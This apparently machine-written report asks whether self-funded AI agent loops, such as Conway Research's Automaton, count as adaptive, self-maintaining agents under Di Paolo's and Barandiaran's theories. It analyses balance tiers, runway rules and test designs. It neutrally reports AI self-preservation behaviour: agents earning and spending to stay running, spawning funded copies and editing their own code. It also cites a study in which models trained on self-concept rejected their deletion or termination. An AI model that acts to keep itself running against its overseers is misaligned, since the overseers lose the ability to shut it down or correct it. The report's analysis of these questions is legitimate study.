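# Judging whether an AI system that manages its own compute and energy is a self-maintaining agent

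## What adaptivity means and where the idea comes from

Some AI systems now pay for the computers they run on. Conway Research's *Automaton*, open-source software from 2026, gives an AI agent a cryptocurrency wallet and lets it buy its own computing. The agent switches to a cheaper model as its money runs low, and stops when the balance reaches zero. An animal short of food also cuts back, and we readily describe it as looking after itself. But the software's behavior can be described more simply, as a program switching models when its balance crosses thresholds that someone wrote into the code.

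Adaptivity is a system's capacity to detect whether it is moving toward or away from the limits of its own survival, and to act accordingly. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo introduced the idea in 2005 with organisms in mind. In 2009 he, the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and Marieke Rohde made it part of a definition of an agent. Their definition does not require an agent to be alive, so it makes sense to use it to judge whether a program is one.

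The program in this case is an agent loop, which repeatedly calls an AI model, carries out the actions the model chooses and feeds back the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version in OpenAI's coding assistant. The program assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which replies with a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the model replies without a request. Every call uses compute, meaning the processor time, memory and hosting that an AI system needs to run. The prompt includes the conversation history, so it grows as the work proceeds, and a single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls.

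OpenAI's assistant hands control back to the user when it finishes, whereas Conway Research designed a loop that runs continuously without a user. The result is a self-funded agent, an agent loop that pays its running costs from money it earns or controls.

### Self-production and its all-or-nothing norm

Di Paolo started from autopoiesis, or self-production, a theory of life that the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the 1970s. A self-producing system is a network of processes that makes its own components, and those components keep the network going and set it apart from its surroundings. The standard example is a living cell. Chemical reactions inside the cell build and repair its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting molecules together so that the reactions can continue.

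*Adaptivity* (Barandiaran and Moreno, 2008) gives the example of the transport of chemicals through a cell's membrane. The membrane keeps certain chemicals inside the cell at the levels that some reactions need, and those reactions help produce the membrane. If the transport stops, the cell cannot go on existing, so something has gone wrong for the cell, whatever an observer may think. A standard of success thus seems to follow from this arrangement without anyone imposing it. In 2002, Varela and Andreas Weber proposed that self-production alone grounds an organism's purposes and the fact that things matter to it.

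Di Paolo agreed that self-production supplies a norm, but objected that this norm only distinguishes a network that is still producing itself from one that has stopped. Suppose someone falls off a cliff. Their heart beats, their cells make proteins and their membranes stay intact until they land, so the standard of self-production gives no reason to call the fall itself bad for them.

The same difficulty arises when a bacterium with enough sugar to live on still swims toward a richer patch. It can stay alive in either place, so under a norm with two values both are equally good, and the theory can't explain why it swims.

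### Di Paolo's definition

Di Paolo needed to account for how things can go better or worse for a system that is still alive. He defines adaptivity, in a passage Barandiaran and Moreno quote in full, as a system's capacity, in some circumstances, to regulate its own states and its relation to its environment when those states are "sufficiently close to the boundary of viability", the limit beyond which the system's organization breaks down. Near that limit, the system distinguishes between tendencies, and acts on them, according to whether they will carry it toward the boundary or away from it. It turns the dangerous tendencies into safe ones, or moves them closer to being safe, so that no future state reaches the boundary "with an outward velocity".

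Distinguishing tendencies means responding to whether the system is moving toward the boundary or away from it. Two adaptive bacteria with the same amount of sugar left will behave differently if one is in water that is getting richer and the other is in water that is getting poorer. On a strict reading, a device that responded only to its distance from the boundary, and not to whether that distance was growing or shrinking, would not distinguish tendencies.

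A system turns or slows a tendency by altering the rate at which *d* changes. It has to make a shrinking *d* grow, or at least shrink more slowly, and *d* must have stopped shrinking if it ever reaches zero. Slowing the decline is therefore not always enough. If a self-funded agent with no income halves its spending, its balance will still run out, only later.

The phrase "in some circumstances" allows for failure. An animal can be adaptive and still die of a poison that acts faster than its body can respond. The restriction to states near the boundary fits the cliff example better than the sugar example, because a bacterium that already has enough to live on may be nowhere near its limit. Barandiaran and Moreno address this by observing that regulation in most organisms serves both to avoid danger and to improve conditions that are already tolerable. This is surely right about organisms,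 but it goes beyond Di Paolo's wording.

### Why a candle is robust and not adaptive

Many things survive disturbances without meeting this definition. Robustness is the ability to survive disturbances, whether or not the system detects or counteracts them. A candle flame is somewhat robust because it recovers after a draught bends it.

Flames and hurricanes are dissipative systems, patterns that last only while energy and matter flow through them. Egbert (2021), in *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets*, contrasts them with rocks. A rock lasts until something destroys it, whereas a dissipative system is constantly falling apart and persists because repair or replacement keeps pace with the decay. Its existence is a process with a rate, so we can measure how well it is persisting, which we can't do for a rock. A dissipative system can also contribute to its own upkeep, as a candle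 flame does when its heat melts the wax that feeds it.

Still, Barandiaran and Moreno point out that a candle or a hurricane cannot do anything to compensate for new conditions. Its structure lets it absorb changes, but only within a certain margin. As the air around a flame runs out of oxygen, the flame shrinks and goes out, and nothing it does along the way tends to bring in more oxygen.

Egbert describes several non-living dissipative systems that move toward whatever sustains them, so the distinction in these two examples is not one between living things and everything else. Metal spheres partly submerged in oil form branching chains under a high voltage, and the chains reorient themselves to span high voltages, which they need in order to last. In a well-known computer model of two reacting chemicals, spots of one chemical drift toward regions rich in the other, which they consume.

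Egbert's own model is of an oil droplet in water. A reaction on the droplet's surface makes the surface tension uneven, which makes the surface flow, and the flow propels the droplet, mostly toward places where the reaction runs faster. In the laboratory, such droplets move toward higher alkalinity, which favours the reaction. Egbert calls a system's behaviour adaptive and "viability-based" only if the system is a dissipative structure, it changes how it interacts with its environment, the change tends to prolong its existence, and the change responds to how well the structure is currently persisting. The system that qualifies is the combination of reaction, flow and movement, each of which helps to keep the others going. The oil alone does not qualify, because a drop of oil in water is passively stable, like a rock.

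### A regulator inside the system

No part of the droplet works as a sensor or a controller. Barandiaran and Moreno would have a reason not to call it adaptive, because they hold that adaptivity requires a distinct regulating part.

Their account uses the vocabulary of the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who called a quantity an "essential variable" if it must stay within a certain range for the system to continue. They add that in a system that lives on a flow of energy, at least one essential variable will drift toward its limit if the system does nothing, as a cell's stock of fuel does. They also note that such a system cannot directly control some of its essential variables. For example, a bacterium cannot set the amount of sugar in the water outside by changing something inside itself, so it can keep that variable in range only by interacting with its environment.

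According to Barandiaran and Moreno, the reactions that build the simplest self-producing systems also stabilize them against disturbance, and the part that regulates cannot be separated from the part it regulates. They call this structural stability and class it as a kind of robustness. Larger and more complicated systems are more fragile, so they need a regulating subsystem that is partly decoupled from the processes it regulates. The subsystem's state can change without the basic metabolism changing too, but its effects still serve the metabolism. Barandiaran and Moreno reason that whatever distinguishes one tendency from another, and compensates for it, must be distinct from what it acts on.

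Their closest example of life without adaptivity is *Buchnera aphidicola*, a bacterium that lives inside certain insects. The host provides food and almost constant conditions, and the bacterium continues to produce itself even though its adaptive mechanisms have largely degenerated.

Barandiaran and Moreno take both of their examples of a decoupled regulator from *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. It normally feeds on glucose. When glucose is very scarce and another sugar, lactose, is abundant, lactose switches on a set of dormant genes that the cell uses to build the machinery for digesting it. Biologists call this mechanism the lac operon. Barandiaran and Moreno count it as adaptive because the genes are decoupled from the digestion they control. They do not count it as agency, because nearly everything that changes is inside the cell.

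They reserve the term "adaptive agency" for regulation that passes through the environment and back, as when *E. coli* swims up a sugar gradient. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) describes the two movements the bacterium uses. When it rotates its flagella counter-clockwise, it runs in a roughly straight line. When it briefly rotates them the other way, it tumbles and ends up pointing in a more or less random direction. A signalling pathway compares the present concentration of an attractive chemical with the recent past. If the concentration is rising, the bacterium runs; otherwise it tumbles. Runs up the gradient therefore last longer, and over many repetitions the bacterium moves toward higher concentrations. Each movement changes what the cell detects next, which changes how it moves.

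The favourite example in the literature is how bacteria swim in response to chemicals. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims toward some chemicals it cannot digest and ignores some that it digests readily. Biologists concluded that the bacterium responds to chemicals outside the cell regardless of the state of its metabolism. Egbert and colleagues review later evidence that weakens this conclusion. Other researchers saw *E. coli* move toward glycerol, a food that had not attracted it in Adler's work, and its movement toward oxygen depends on its using the oxygen. *E. coli* now seems to have two kinds of mechanism, one that depends on metabolism and one that does not. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, found in simulations that a basic version of either kind alone fails to prolong survival in some situations, and that a simple switch between them can combine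 the two.

So the textbook bacterium climbing a gradient may be tracking a stand-in for what it needs, which is usually good enough. If a mutant that can no longer digest a sugar keeps swimming toward it, that shows the mutant is responding to the stand-in and not to the need itself. Egbert recommends a general test of this kind, which is to change what the system needs and see whether its behaviour changes too.

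The 2010 model also counts against requiring a separate regulator. Its simulated bacteria have no sensors or signalling pathway. Their probability of tumbling is proportional to the concentration of a substance their metabolism produces, so a well-fed bacterium stays more or less where it is and a hungry one moves on. Egbert and colleagues argue that the overall pattern of behaviour makes it adaptive, whatever mechanism produces it. Barandiaran, who had insisted on decoupling two years earlier, was a co-author. It seems best to treat a partly decoupled regulator as a common way of being adaptive and useful evidence of adaptivity, but not as part of the definition.

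### From adaptivity to agency

In 2009, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde asked in *Defining Agency* what a system needs to count as an agent. They started from a description they hoped was uncontroversial: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, within a specific environment. They drew three conditions from it.

The individuality condition requires the system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A cell does this by building its own membrane, whereas a desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because someone finds it convenient to group them. The authors argue that if drawing the line always took an observer, the observer would need another observer to count as an individual, and so on without end.

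The condition they call interactional asymmetry requires the system to be an active source of what passes between it and its environment. This took some work to pin down. One might say that the agent is whichever side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work and is still flying somewhere. One might look for statistical signs of which side causes what. But someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it differ physically for only a split second, and only the dive is an action. The authors settled on something weaker than causation, which they write as follows:

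dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), with p ∈ Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that shape their coupling, or ongoing exchange. The equations for dS/dt and dE/dt treat system and environment alike. The asymmetry comes from p, the conditions that the system itself can alter, which it does only during some interval of time T. For example, a cliff diver changes p with a few muscle movements at the edge, going from standing on rock to falling freely. Gravity then drives the fall. An agent adjusts the conditions of its coupling in this way repeatedly and systematically, though not all the time.

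The remaining condition is normativity. An agent can fail at what it is doing, unlike a planet, which cannot fail to obey the law of gravitation. The standard by which the agent fails must come from its own organization. This report uses "own norm" for a standard of success set by what the system needs in order to exist, and "assigned norm" for one set by a designer, operator or user. A system with only assigned norms does not meet the condition.

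The authors try the conditions on a handful of cases:

| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
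| Bacterium swimming in response to its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The kitten is perhaps the most instructive example. The warmth meets a need set by the kitten's own body, but the kitten is not the agent because its mother controls the exchange.

These conditions lead to a definition with a short and a long form. In the short form, an agent is an autonomous organization that can adaptively regulate its coupling with the environment "according to the norms established by its own viability conditions". In the long form, a system is autonomous if it is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and any process would tend to run down if cut off from the network. This tendency is the system's precariousness. The system also depends on conditions in its environment. An autonomous system is an agent if it also alters the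 constraints on its coupling with the environment in ways that help to maintain some of its own processes.

Read literally, that last requirement is looser than Di Paolo's 2005 definition, since a change could help maintain the system without the system having distinguished one tendency from another. Elsewhere in the paper, Barandiaran and colleagues close this gap by requiring the agent to compensate for deviations from a norm, with both the norm and the compensation coming from within. In a footnote, they add that the regulation has to come from the system as a whole. A subsystem that applies a fixed norm regardless of what the rest of the system is doing acts on the system like an outside constraint. A script that compares a bank balance with thresholds a programmer chose in advance looks very much like such a subsystem.

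The definition does not exclude software in principle. The processes in the network may be chemical reactions, but the authors also mention patterns of brain activity and social habits, and they state that being alive is sufficient but not necessary for agency. They offer the definition as a proposal, open to revision in light of new models and experiments.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, have since applied the three conditions to large language models such as those behind ChatGPT. They find that a language model lacks individuality, because its own activity does not produce it or even directly affect it. It lacks normativity, because it generates no norms or goals of its own. It partly lacks interactional asymmetry, because it does not start and sustain its exchanges with the world. A self-funded agent loop comes closer to meeting the conditions of interactional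 asymmetry, because it can run for days without anyone sending it a message, and individuality, because it can spend all its money and stop running. It is much harder to say whether it has a norm of its own.

Di Paolo held that adaptivity without self-production yields neither meaning nor agency. His definition of adaptivity refers to a boundary of viability, and one can draw a boundary around nearly anything. A thermostat keeps a room near 23 degrees, and a more elaborate one could track the trend in temperature and act early. But as Barandiaran and Moreno observe, the target temperature has nothing to do with the thermostat's own existence. In a self-producing system, the regulation protects the state that allows the system to exist. Di Paolo criticized self-production for giving too coarse a norm, but he never suggested that adaptivity could supply a norm on its own.

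Some researchers have already applied this theory to AI agents. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents built on language models, each with a budget that shrank with every call to the model, and chose to count an empty budget as the agent's death. None of the six earned enough to keep going. The researchers cite Di Paolo's 2005 paper and the 2009 definition, and write that the budget "makes persistence normative". They also state that they claim neither autopoiesis nor closure, the mutual dependence in which each process in a system relies on others and helps sustain others. If Di Paolo is right, the budget cannot give the agents a norm of their own without these properties, however well they manage their money.

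## Choosing which system to judge and listing what would end it

In the OpenLife experiment, the researchers counted an agent as dead once its budget ran out. But the language model behind it was unchanged and could have powered another agent a minute later. Whether anything had ended depends on what we take the agent to be. A membrane marks the boundary of a cell, but for software somebody has to choose the boundary, and that choice can decide whether the system counts as self-maintaining before anyone has looked at how it behaves.

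Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, give the example of a company deleting a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training produced). If the system is those exact weights and no other copy exists, the company has destroyed it. If the system is a family of related models, the family has become smaller. If the system is a goal that the model was pursuing, the system still exists as long as something else pursues the same goal.

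### Five candidates

Someone who talks about a self-funded agent might mean any of these:

| Candidate | What would end it | What it could do about that |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's weights | Loss of every copy, or retraining that changes the numbers | Nothing |
| One running process | The process stopping, even if someone has saved its contents | Earn and save money while it runs |
| The agent loop with its files and wallet | Permanent loss of the files or keys, and perhaps an empty balance | Earn, cut costs, change models, rent other hosting |
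| A line of copies | Loss of the last copy | Pay for further copies |
| The firm with its staff and machines | Insolvency or closure | Raise money, hire people, replace machines, contract for power |

The weights are the easiest to rule out. They are stored numbers that do nothing until a program uses them, so they can't detect a threat or respond to one. They would also stay the same even if every agent that uses the model ran out of money.

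A running process can act, but it usually doesn't last long. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the model as stable until someone retrains it, the configured agent as lasting for a session or a task, and the running process as short-lived. Thousands of processes can run the same configured agent at once. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) ran an agent on a public blockchain for 2.36 days. The run stopped twice on the host machine and had to resume, so if an agent is one process, this was arguably three agents. Suzuki treats it as one, identified by a cryptographic key and the chain of steps signed with that key.

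Most people who say an agent pays its own way probably have in mind the loop together with its files and wallet, in which case the model is a replaceable part. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes an agent called Ada whose values, voice and memories are all stored in files outside the model. A program inserts them into the prompt at each call, so Ada could run on a different model.

The choice of system matters for Automaton, which saves money by switching to a cheaper model. If the system is the loop with its files, it survives the switch and spends less. But Beckmann and Butlin consider a "virtual instance" a candidate for an AI mind, and *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports their argument that a change of model ends that instance, even if the user sees one continuous conversation. If the system is the virtual instance, it responds to a shortage of money by ending itself, and a new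 instance takes over the wallet.

A line of copies can outlast any of its members. An Automaton agent can start a child agent on a new server, give it some money and write its first instructions. The child has its own wallet, so it can run out of money while its parent prospers. Conway Research expects selection to determine which lines survive, but selection acts on a line from outside. For the line to regulate itself, something in it would have to detect that few copies were left and respond. It is also unclear what counts as a member. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that a copy of an agent may include only the weights, or the weights and the instructions, or the whole conversation so far, and that it is hard to say which of two copies is the original.

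The firm is the most likely of the five to pass. It can borrow, hire, repair its machines and sign contracts for power. But people do much of its sensing and deciding, and a self-maintaining firm would be nothing new. If the firm qualifies, its software still may not, just as a pacemaker doesn't maintain itself even though the person wearing it does.

Under the 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, a process that affects the system without depending on it belongs to the environment. A cloud provider's data centre affects a self-funded agent but would carry on without it, so the data centre is part of the agent's environment, as is the power station that supplies it. This rule also allows self-maintaining systems to overlap, so a self-maintaining agent could in theory exist inside a self-maintaining firm.

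An agent's description of itself is weak evidence of where the system ends. Hao and Ho trained five openly available models on short statements about what the word "I" refers to, after removing anything that expressed a preference or an intention. They then gave the models hypothetical proposals to approve or reject. Models trained to identify with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. Models trained to identify with the running process rejected its termination 52 points more often. The models were answering multiple-choice questions and could not act on their answers. Still, 1,200 short dialogues were enough to change what a model described as itself and what it objected to losing.

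For a self-funded agent, the sensible system to judge is the loop together with its files and wallet, because this includes both the balance and the program that acts on it. This choice only settles which system the remaining questions are about. It does not show that the system is an individual in the sense of the 2009 definition of an agent.

### What a self-funded agent needs to keep running

The list below gives Ashby's essential variables for an agent that rents a server and pays for each call to someone else's model.

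| Essential variable | Can the agent sense it? | Can the agent influence it? | What is beyond its reach? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balance | Yes | Yes, by earning more or spending less | Whether customers pay, and what suppliers charge |
| Access to a model | Yes, when calls succeed or fail | Partly, by paying or changing models | The provider's decision to serve it |
| Hosting | Partly, from bills and the state of its server | Partly, by paying or renting elsewhere | The host's decision to switch the server off |
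| Credentials | Partly, from expiry dates and failed logins | Partly, by renewing them and keeping them safe | The issuer's decision to revoke them |
| Stored memory | Yes, by reading its files | Yes, by writing and backing them up | The physical disk |
| Hardware | Barely, from errors and slow responses | Only by renting a different machine | Repair and replacement |
| Electricity | No | No | The whole supply |

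The balance is the easiest of these to follow. Conway Research's program puts the current balance into the prompt at every turn, and a separate scheduled program checks it even while the loop sleeps. The balance is also the variable that drifts toward its limit if the agent does nothing.

Some credentials, by contrast, fail without warning. An API key (the code that lets a program use a paid service) with no expiry date works normally until the provider revokes it, then stops working altogether. An agent can therefore show adaptivity only with variables that give some warning.

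Electricity is out of reach because a self-funded agent normally buys compute from a company that owns the machines. That company pays the electricity bill, arranges the backup supply and recovers the cost through its prices. The agent may see a higher price without being able to tell what caused it, and if the power fails, the agent stops. Someone else usually buys the machines too. Automaton's creator, for example, reported buying more physical servers for the agents to rent. A program that controlled a data centre's power supply would need a different table, with electricity within its reach and perhaps no balance.

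An agent can have an account without having any influence over it. In an extended version of Suzuki's system, the agent could take its next step only if the blockchain was running, its account was above a fixed floor, a computer had produced a cryptographic proof of the step, and the holder of a particular key had signed the agent's input. The operator ran the computer and held the key. The agent earned nothing and paid the same fee for every step, so it could change how fast its balance fell only by stopping.

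### Breaking even

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give a condition for when an agent can support itself. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can sustain its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and can plan and act through digital interfaces without continuing human involvement. Such an agent funds itself if its expected revenue at least covers its operating costs over some period, such as a day or a week:

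E[R] ≥ C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is the agent's revenue over the period, and E[R] is its expected revenue. C_inf is the cost of running the model, C_tool the cost of external tools and services, C_cloud the cost of servers and storage, C_tx the fees on cryptocurrency transactions, and C_retry the money spent on failed attempts. Electricity has no separate term because the agent pays for it through the price of servers and model calls.

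Qu and colleagues mention one system that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run and a different agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. A single agent with that cost and that income would spend $168 a week and have $32 left. But if it started the week with $30 and received the $200 in one payment at the end, it would run out of money after 30 hours. The condition concerns the expected total over a period, so an agent can satisfy it and still run out of money before the period ends. To survive this week, the agent would need a larger reserve, an earlier payment or lower costs.

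Qu and colleagues argue that an agent could get by on profits from a narrow kind of work, or on intermittent profits. That seems right if its reserves last between profitable periods. They also point out that shutting down the host can disable an agent however much money it has. Breaking even therefore protects one row of the table directly, and several others only while the suppliers cooperate.

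They admit that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects, in which a leading agent succeeded at only 2.5% of the work in 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this figure is a poor guide to what they can do now. They also found no comprehensive benchmark that counts both what an agent earns and what it costs to run, and both are needed to tell whether it makes a profit.

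Making a profit would not show that a system is adaptive. A vending machine can take in more money than it costs to run without detecting anything about its finances.

### Is an empty balance an end or a pause?

A dead cell can't start again when someone adds food, because its membrane and machinery have broken down, but an agent that stops for lack of money usually leaves its code, memory and keys intact on a disk. Conway Research provides a command that lets an agent's creator add funds. Build or die's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* describes a marketplace where an agent that has used up its deposit spends 24 hours in a state called "dying", during which its owner can rescue it with a payment. So it isn't obvious that an agent with no money left has reached its viability boundary, since it may only have paused.

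The case for calling zero a boundary starts from the 2009 definition, which requires that each process in the network tend to run down if isolated. An agent's activity seems to fit, because without money the agent can't call the model, without the model it can't work, and without work it earns no money. The files remain, but the definition is about processes, and Barandiaran and colleagues write that a frozen snapshot of such a system is "nothing but a picture of a dead organization". On this view, restarting the agent builds a new system from an old plan. If someone rebuilt a dead bacterium molecule by molecule from a complete record, we wouldn't conclude that the original had never died.

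Living cells, like software, can be stopped and restarted. Laboratories routinely keep them in liquid nitrogen and thaw them years later, and nobody takes this as proof that cells aren't precarious.

A laboratory that wants to preserve a cell has to freeze it before it starves, because starvation destroys the cell's organization. Running out of money doesn't damage an agent's files. The agent usually stops because of a rule in its code or because a supplier refuses to serve it.

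In Suzuki's system, for example, a program on the blockchain charged the agent 10,000 lamports for each step (a lamport is a billionth of a unit of the blockchain's currency) and rejected any step if the account held 10 million lamports or less. Over 168 steps, the balance fell from 12 million to 10.32 million, so another 32 steps would have brought it to this floor. Suzuki also drained a disposable agent's account below the floor, and the program rejected its next step. Suzuki declines to call the floor a "metabolic-viability condition" because anyone could have topped up the account.

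The requirement about isolated processes raises another problem for software. A chemical reaction separated from the rest of a cell runs down as its ingredients run out and its enzymes degrade, but a program separated from the rest of an agent can keep looping or waiting for as long as the machine has power. The host replaces worn-out disks whether or not the agent exists. Barandiaran and Almendros likewise hold that ChatGPT operates without precariousness. Unlike ChatGPT, a self-funded agent loses its hosting if it stops earning, but this happens because a supplier withdraws the service, and the supplier could decide not to.

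Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, help explain why both sides can sound right. They distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility in a glider, a small pattern that moves across the grid in a computer simulation called the Game of Life. They argue that each kind of fragility depends on which features of a system we build into its definition and which have to emerge, and can therefore fall apart without upkeep. An agent defined by its stored files persists between runs without doing anything, while one defined as the continuing activity of earning, paying and calling a model needs constant upkeep and ends when its balance reaches zero.

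If the candidate is the loop together with its files and wallet, an empty balance looks more like a pause, since the files survive. The candidate ends later, when the host deletes the unpaid disk or someone loses the only copy of the wallet's key. Before then, a stopped agent may deteriorate as its credentials expire, its domain names lapse and its customers go elsewhere. If the agent had been renewing these things while it ran, stopping begins a real decline. How serious a stop is depends on how long a restart remains possible and how much of the agent's business would be left to resume.

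A zero balance still matters because it is the last point at which the agent can do anything for itself. After that, only someone else's money can restart it, and the agent benefits without acting, like the kitten warmed by its mother.

### Common errors

It is easy to switch from one candidate system to another partway through an argument. For example, the claim that an agent pays for its own servers, has survived three model upgrades and will die if its money runs out may describe two different systems. The loop with its wallet pays for the servers and survives the upgrades, but only the running process is certain to end when the money runs out. *How to Count AIs* describes an imagined agent that begins as one version of Claude and gradually receives new weights, new instructions and new context. Anyone who calls this a single agent throughout has to accept that it survived losing its original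 weights, so they can't later count a change of model as its death.

Another error is to treat a failed task as the end of the system, when failure affects survival only through its effect on an essential variable. An agent that fails at a freelance job may lose the fee and still have enough money to run for months. It may also do every job well and run out of money because the jobs pay less than the model calls cost.

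Designers' labels can mislead too. In a funding proposal, PetriLabs planned to give each of its agents $10 in a digital currency and let it pay for its own computing. An agent that ran out of money would die "permanently", while a full record of its behaviour stayed in an archive. Its death would be permanent because the experimenters had a rule against restarting it. Build or die claims that agents that cover their own costs "live indefinitely", but they could do so only while the marketplace, the model provider and the power company also stayed in business.

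## Testing whether the system notices and corrects a coming shortage

Money is the easiest of a self-funded agent's needs to experiment with. A tester can raise the agent's costs, cut its income or show it a false balance, and then record what it does.

Under Di Paolo's definition, the system must tell dangerous tendencies from safe ones, and its actions must reverse or at least weaken the dangerous ones. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, object that this is still too vague to measure, because Di Paolo does not specify how near the boundary a system must be before its regulation counts, or how to calculate a tendency. For money, the tendency is easy to calculate as the day's income minus the day's spending. If the result is negative, dividing the balance by the daily loss gives the agent's runway, the time until the money runs out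 at the current net rate.

### A worked example

An agent has 60 dollars, spends 8 a day and earns 2. It loses 6 dollars a day, so its runway is 10 days. After 5 days it has 30 dollars left and switches to a cheaper model. It now spends only 3 a day, but its work is worse and it earns only 1. It now loses 2 dollars a day, so its runway is 15 days.

After the switch, the balance is still falling, but more slowly. If nothing else changes, it will reach zero on day 20 instead of day 10. If the agent then finds new work that raises its earnings to 4 dollars a day, its balance will rise by a dollar a day.

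The slower decline may still have been essential. If the agent began looking for work on the first day and needed 12 days to find it, it would have run out of money on day 10 with the expensive model, but would still have had 16 dollars on day 12 with the cheaper one. Cutting costs can therefore be part of an adaptive response even when it could never be enough by itself.

The tester also has to check that the shortage prompted the search, because a new customer might have turned up anyway. One way is to run two copies of the agent with the same customers and costs, showing one copy its true balance and the other a constant balance of 60 dollars. If the copy that sees its true balance finds work sooner, over enough runs to rule out luck, the agent is responding to its shortage.

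### The Automaton's tiers

Conway Research sorts its agents into four tiers by credit balance. In "normal", an agent uses one of the most capable models and runs its scheduled checks often. In "low_compute", it switches to a cheaper model, checks less often and drops nonessential tasks. In "critical", it makes as few model calls as possible and looks for any way to bring in money. An agent with a balance of zero is classed as "dead" and stops.

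The project's documentation gives no dollar amounts for the other tiers. In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, Tiphis writes as an agent running on the company's servers and mentions entering low-compute mode below 1 dollar and sending distress signals below 10 cents, but this is one user's account, not a specification. *ironclad-schedule 0.9.7*, the scheduling code of a different agent program with similarly named tiers, sets exact limits. An agent is "normal" from 50 cents up to 5 dollars, "low compute" from 10 cents up to 50 cents, and "critical" below 10 cents.

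The Automaton's tiers do rather poorly on the second clause. The low_compute tier only slows the decline. The critical tier is the first in which a shortage prompts the agent to look for income, and by then it may be too late. At the example's reduced loss of 2 dollars a day, 10 cents lasts 72 minutes. An agent that starts looking for customers with 72 minutes left, while making as few model calls as it can, seems unlikely to find any. It may have been looking all along, since it is instructed to earn its keep in every tier, but in that case the shortage didn't prompt the search.

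### Why the balance alone is not enough

The tiers have a more basic problem with the first clause because they depend only on how much money the agent has. They treat an agent with 30 dollars the same whether its balance is rising or falling.

The table compares two rules for switching to a cheaper model. Under the balance rule, the system switches when its balance is 30 dollars or less. Under the runway rule, it switches when its runway is under 7 days.

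| Balance | Spends per day | Earns per day | Runway | Balance rule | Runway rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $30 | $8 | $2 | 5 days | Switch | Switch |
| $30 | $8 | $12 | None, as the balance is growing | Switch | Carry on |
| $30 | $1.50 | $0.50 | 30 days | Switch | Carry on |
| $200 | $110 | $10 | 2 days | Carry on | Switch |

The second agent is in no danger, so switching it to the cheaper model under the balance rule has no benefit. If the switch cuts the agent's spending to 3 dollars a day and halves its earnings, as in the worked example, it will gain 3 dollars a day instead of 4. The last agent is in serious trouble, but the rule won't trigger until the agent has 30 dollars left, which it will lose in about seven hours.

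A runway rule does distinguish tendencies, but it relies on an estimate of recent income and spending, so an agent that gets paid once a week may appear to be failing on the other six days. The rule can also make an agent switch back and forth between models. In the worked example, the agent's runway falls to 7 days when it has 42 dollars left. It switches to the cheaper model, which cuts its daily loss to 2 dollars and raises its runway to 21 days. The rule then no longer requires the cheaper model, so the agent switches back, and its runway drops below 7 days.

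*autonomic_core/economic.rs*, a source file from another agent project, implements a rule of roughly this type. The rule divides the agent's balance by its estimated monthly spending to get the number of months the balance would cover. Above two months, the agent has full freedom. Between one and two months, it prefers cheaper models, and below one month it uses only the cheapest. When the balance reaches zero, the agent stops calling the model but keeps running its scheduled checks.

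The agent with 60 dollars spends 240 in a 30-day month, so under this rule it would use the cheapest model from the start. An agent with the same balance and spending that earned 12 dollars a day would do the same, even though its balance was growing. The program keeps a total of the agent's revenue but does not use it to calculate the ratio. Unless the spending estimate already allows for income, the rule responds to how fast the agent spends, not to whether its balance is falling.

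To keep an agent from flipping back and forth between modes, the same file uses hysteresis, which means the agent enters a mode at one value and leaves it at another. Suppose an agent switches to the cheap model when its balance falls to 30 dollars and returns to the expensive one when it climbs to 35. At 32 dollars, it will still be using the expensive model if its balance is falling and the cheap one if its balance is rising. A tester could mistake this difference for a response to a coming shortage, even though the agent is spending more when its balance is falling than when it is rising.

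The tiers are only part of the Automaton, so none of this settles whether it can notice and correct a coming shortage. At every turn the model receives the conversation history along with the current balance and tier, so it could compare the current balance with earlier ones and work out the trend. The Automaton can also edit most of its own source code while running, so it could in principle replace the balance rule with a better one.

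A simple experiment would show whether the model uses this information. The tester prepares two balance histories that both end at 30 dollars, one falling from 60 and one rising from 10, and keeps everything else the same, so the tier is the same in both. If the agent regularly looks harder for work or cuts its costs more after the falling history, it distinguishes tendencies. If it behaves the same way after both, it has only the tiers, which do not meet the first clause.

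### Cutting costs, paying bills and changing the terms

A system can respond to a shortage in several ways, some more relevant than others to whether it meets the 2009 definition of an agent, which requires a system to regulate its coupling with its environment.

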